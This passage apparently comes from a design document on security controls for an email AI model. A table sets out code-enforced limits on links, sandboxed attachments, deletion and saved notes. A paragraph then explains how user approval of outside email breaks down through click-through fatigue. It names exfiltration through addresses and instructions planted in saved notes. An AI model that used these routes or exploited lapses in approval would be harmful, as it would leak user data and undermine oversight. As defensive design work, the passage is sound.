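| Open a link or load an image | Code refuses outside addresses | None | An address can carry data out, and a summary rarely needs the page |
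| Run a program on an attachment | The sandbox contains only that attachment and has no network | Training against harmful commands | The limit is exact and blocks almost nothing useful |
| File or archive a message | Code keeps a record and offers an undo button | The model chooses the folder | Mistakes are frequent but cheap to reverse |
| Delete a message | Code keeps it for 30 days, and the assistant can't shorten the delay | The model suggests what to delete | The delay turns a permanent loss into a temporary one |
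| Save a note for later | Code records the source, and a note from outside can't authorise an action | A classifier checks notes when a session starts | A planted instruction would otherwise return in every session |

The approval step for outside email is the control most likely to fail under heavy use. If the employee sends 40 messages a day through the assistant and eight go to customers, she can reasonably read eight approval screens. A colleague in sales who sends 60 a day to customers would soon click through without reading. For him, the company could keep a list of known customers and let the assistant send them public documents without asking, while code still holds anything labeled confidential. Someone would have to maintain the list and the labels, and email to customers not on the list would still need his approval.
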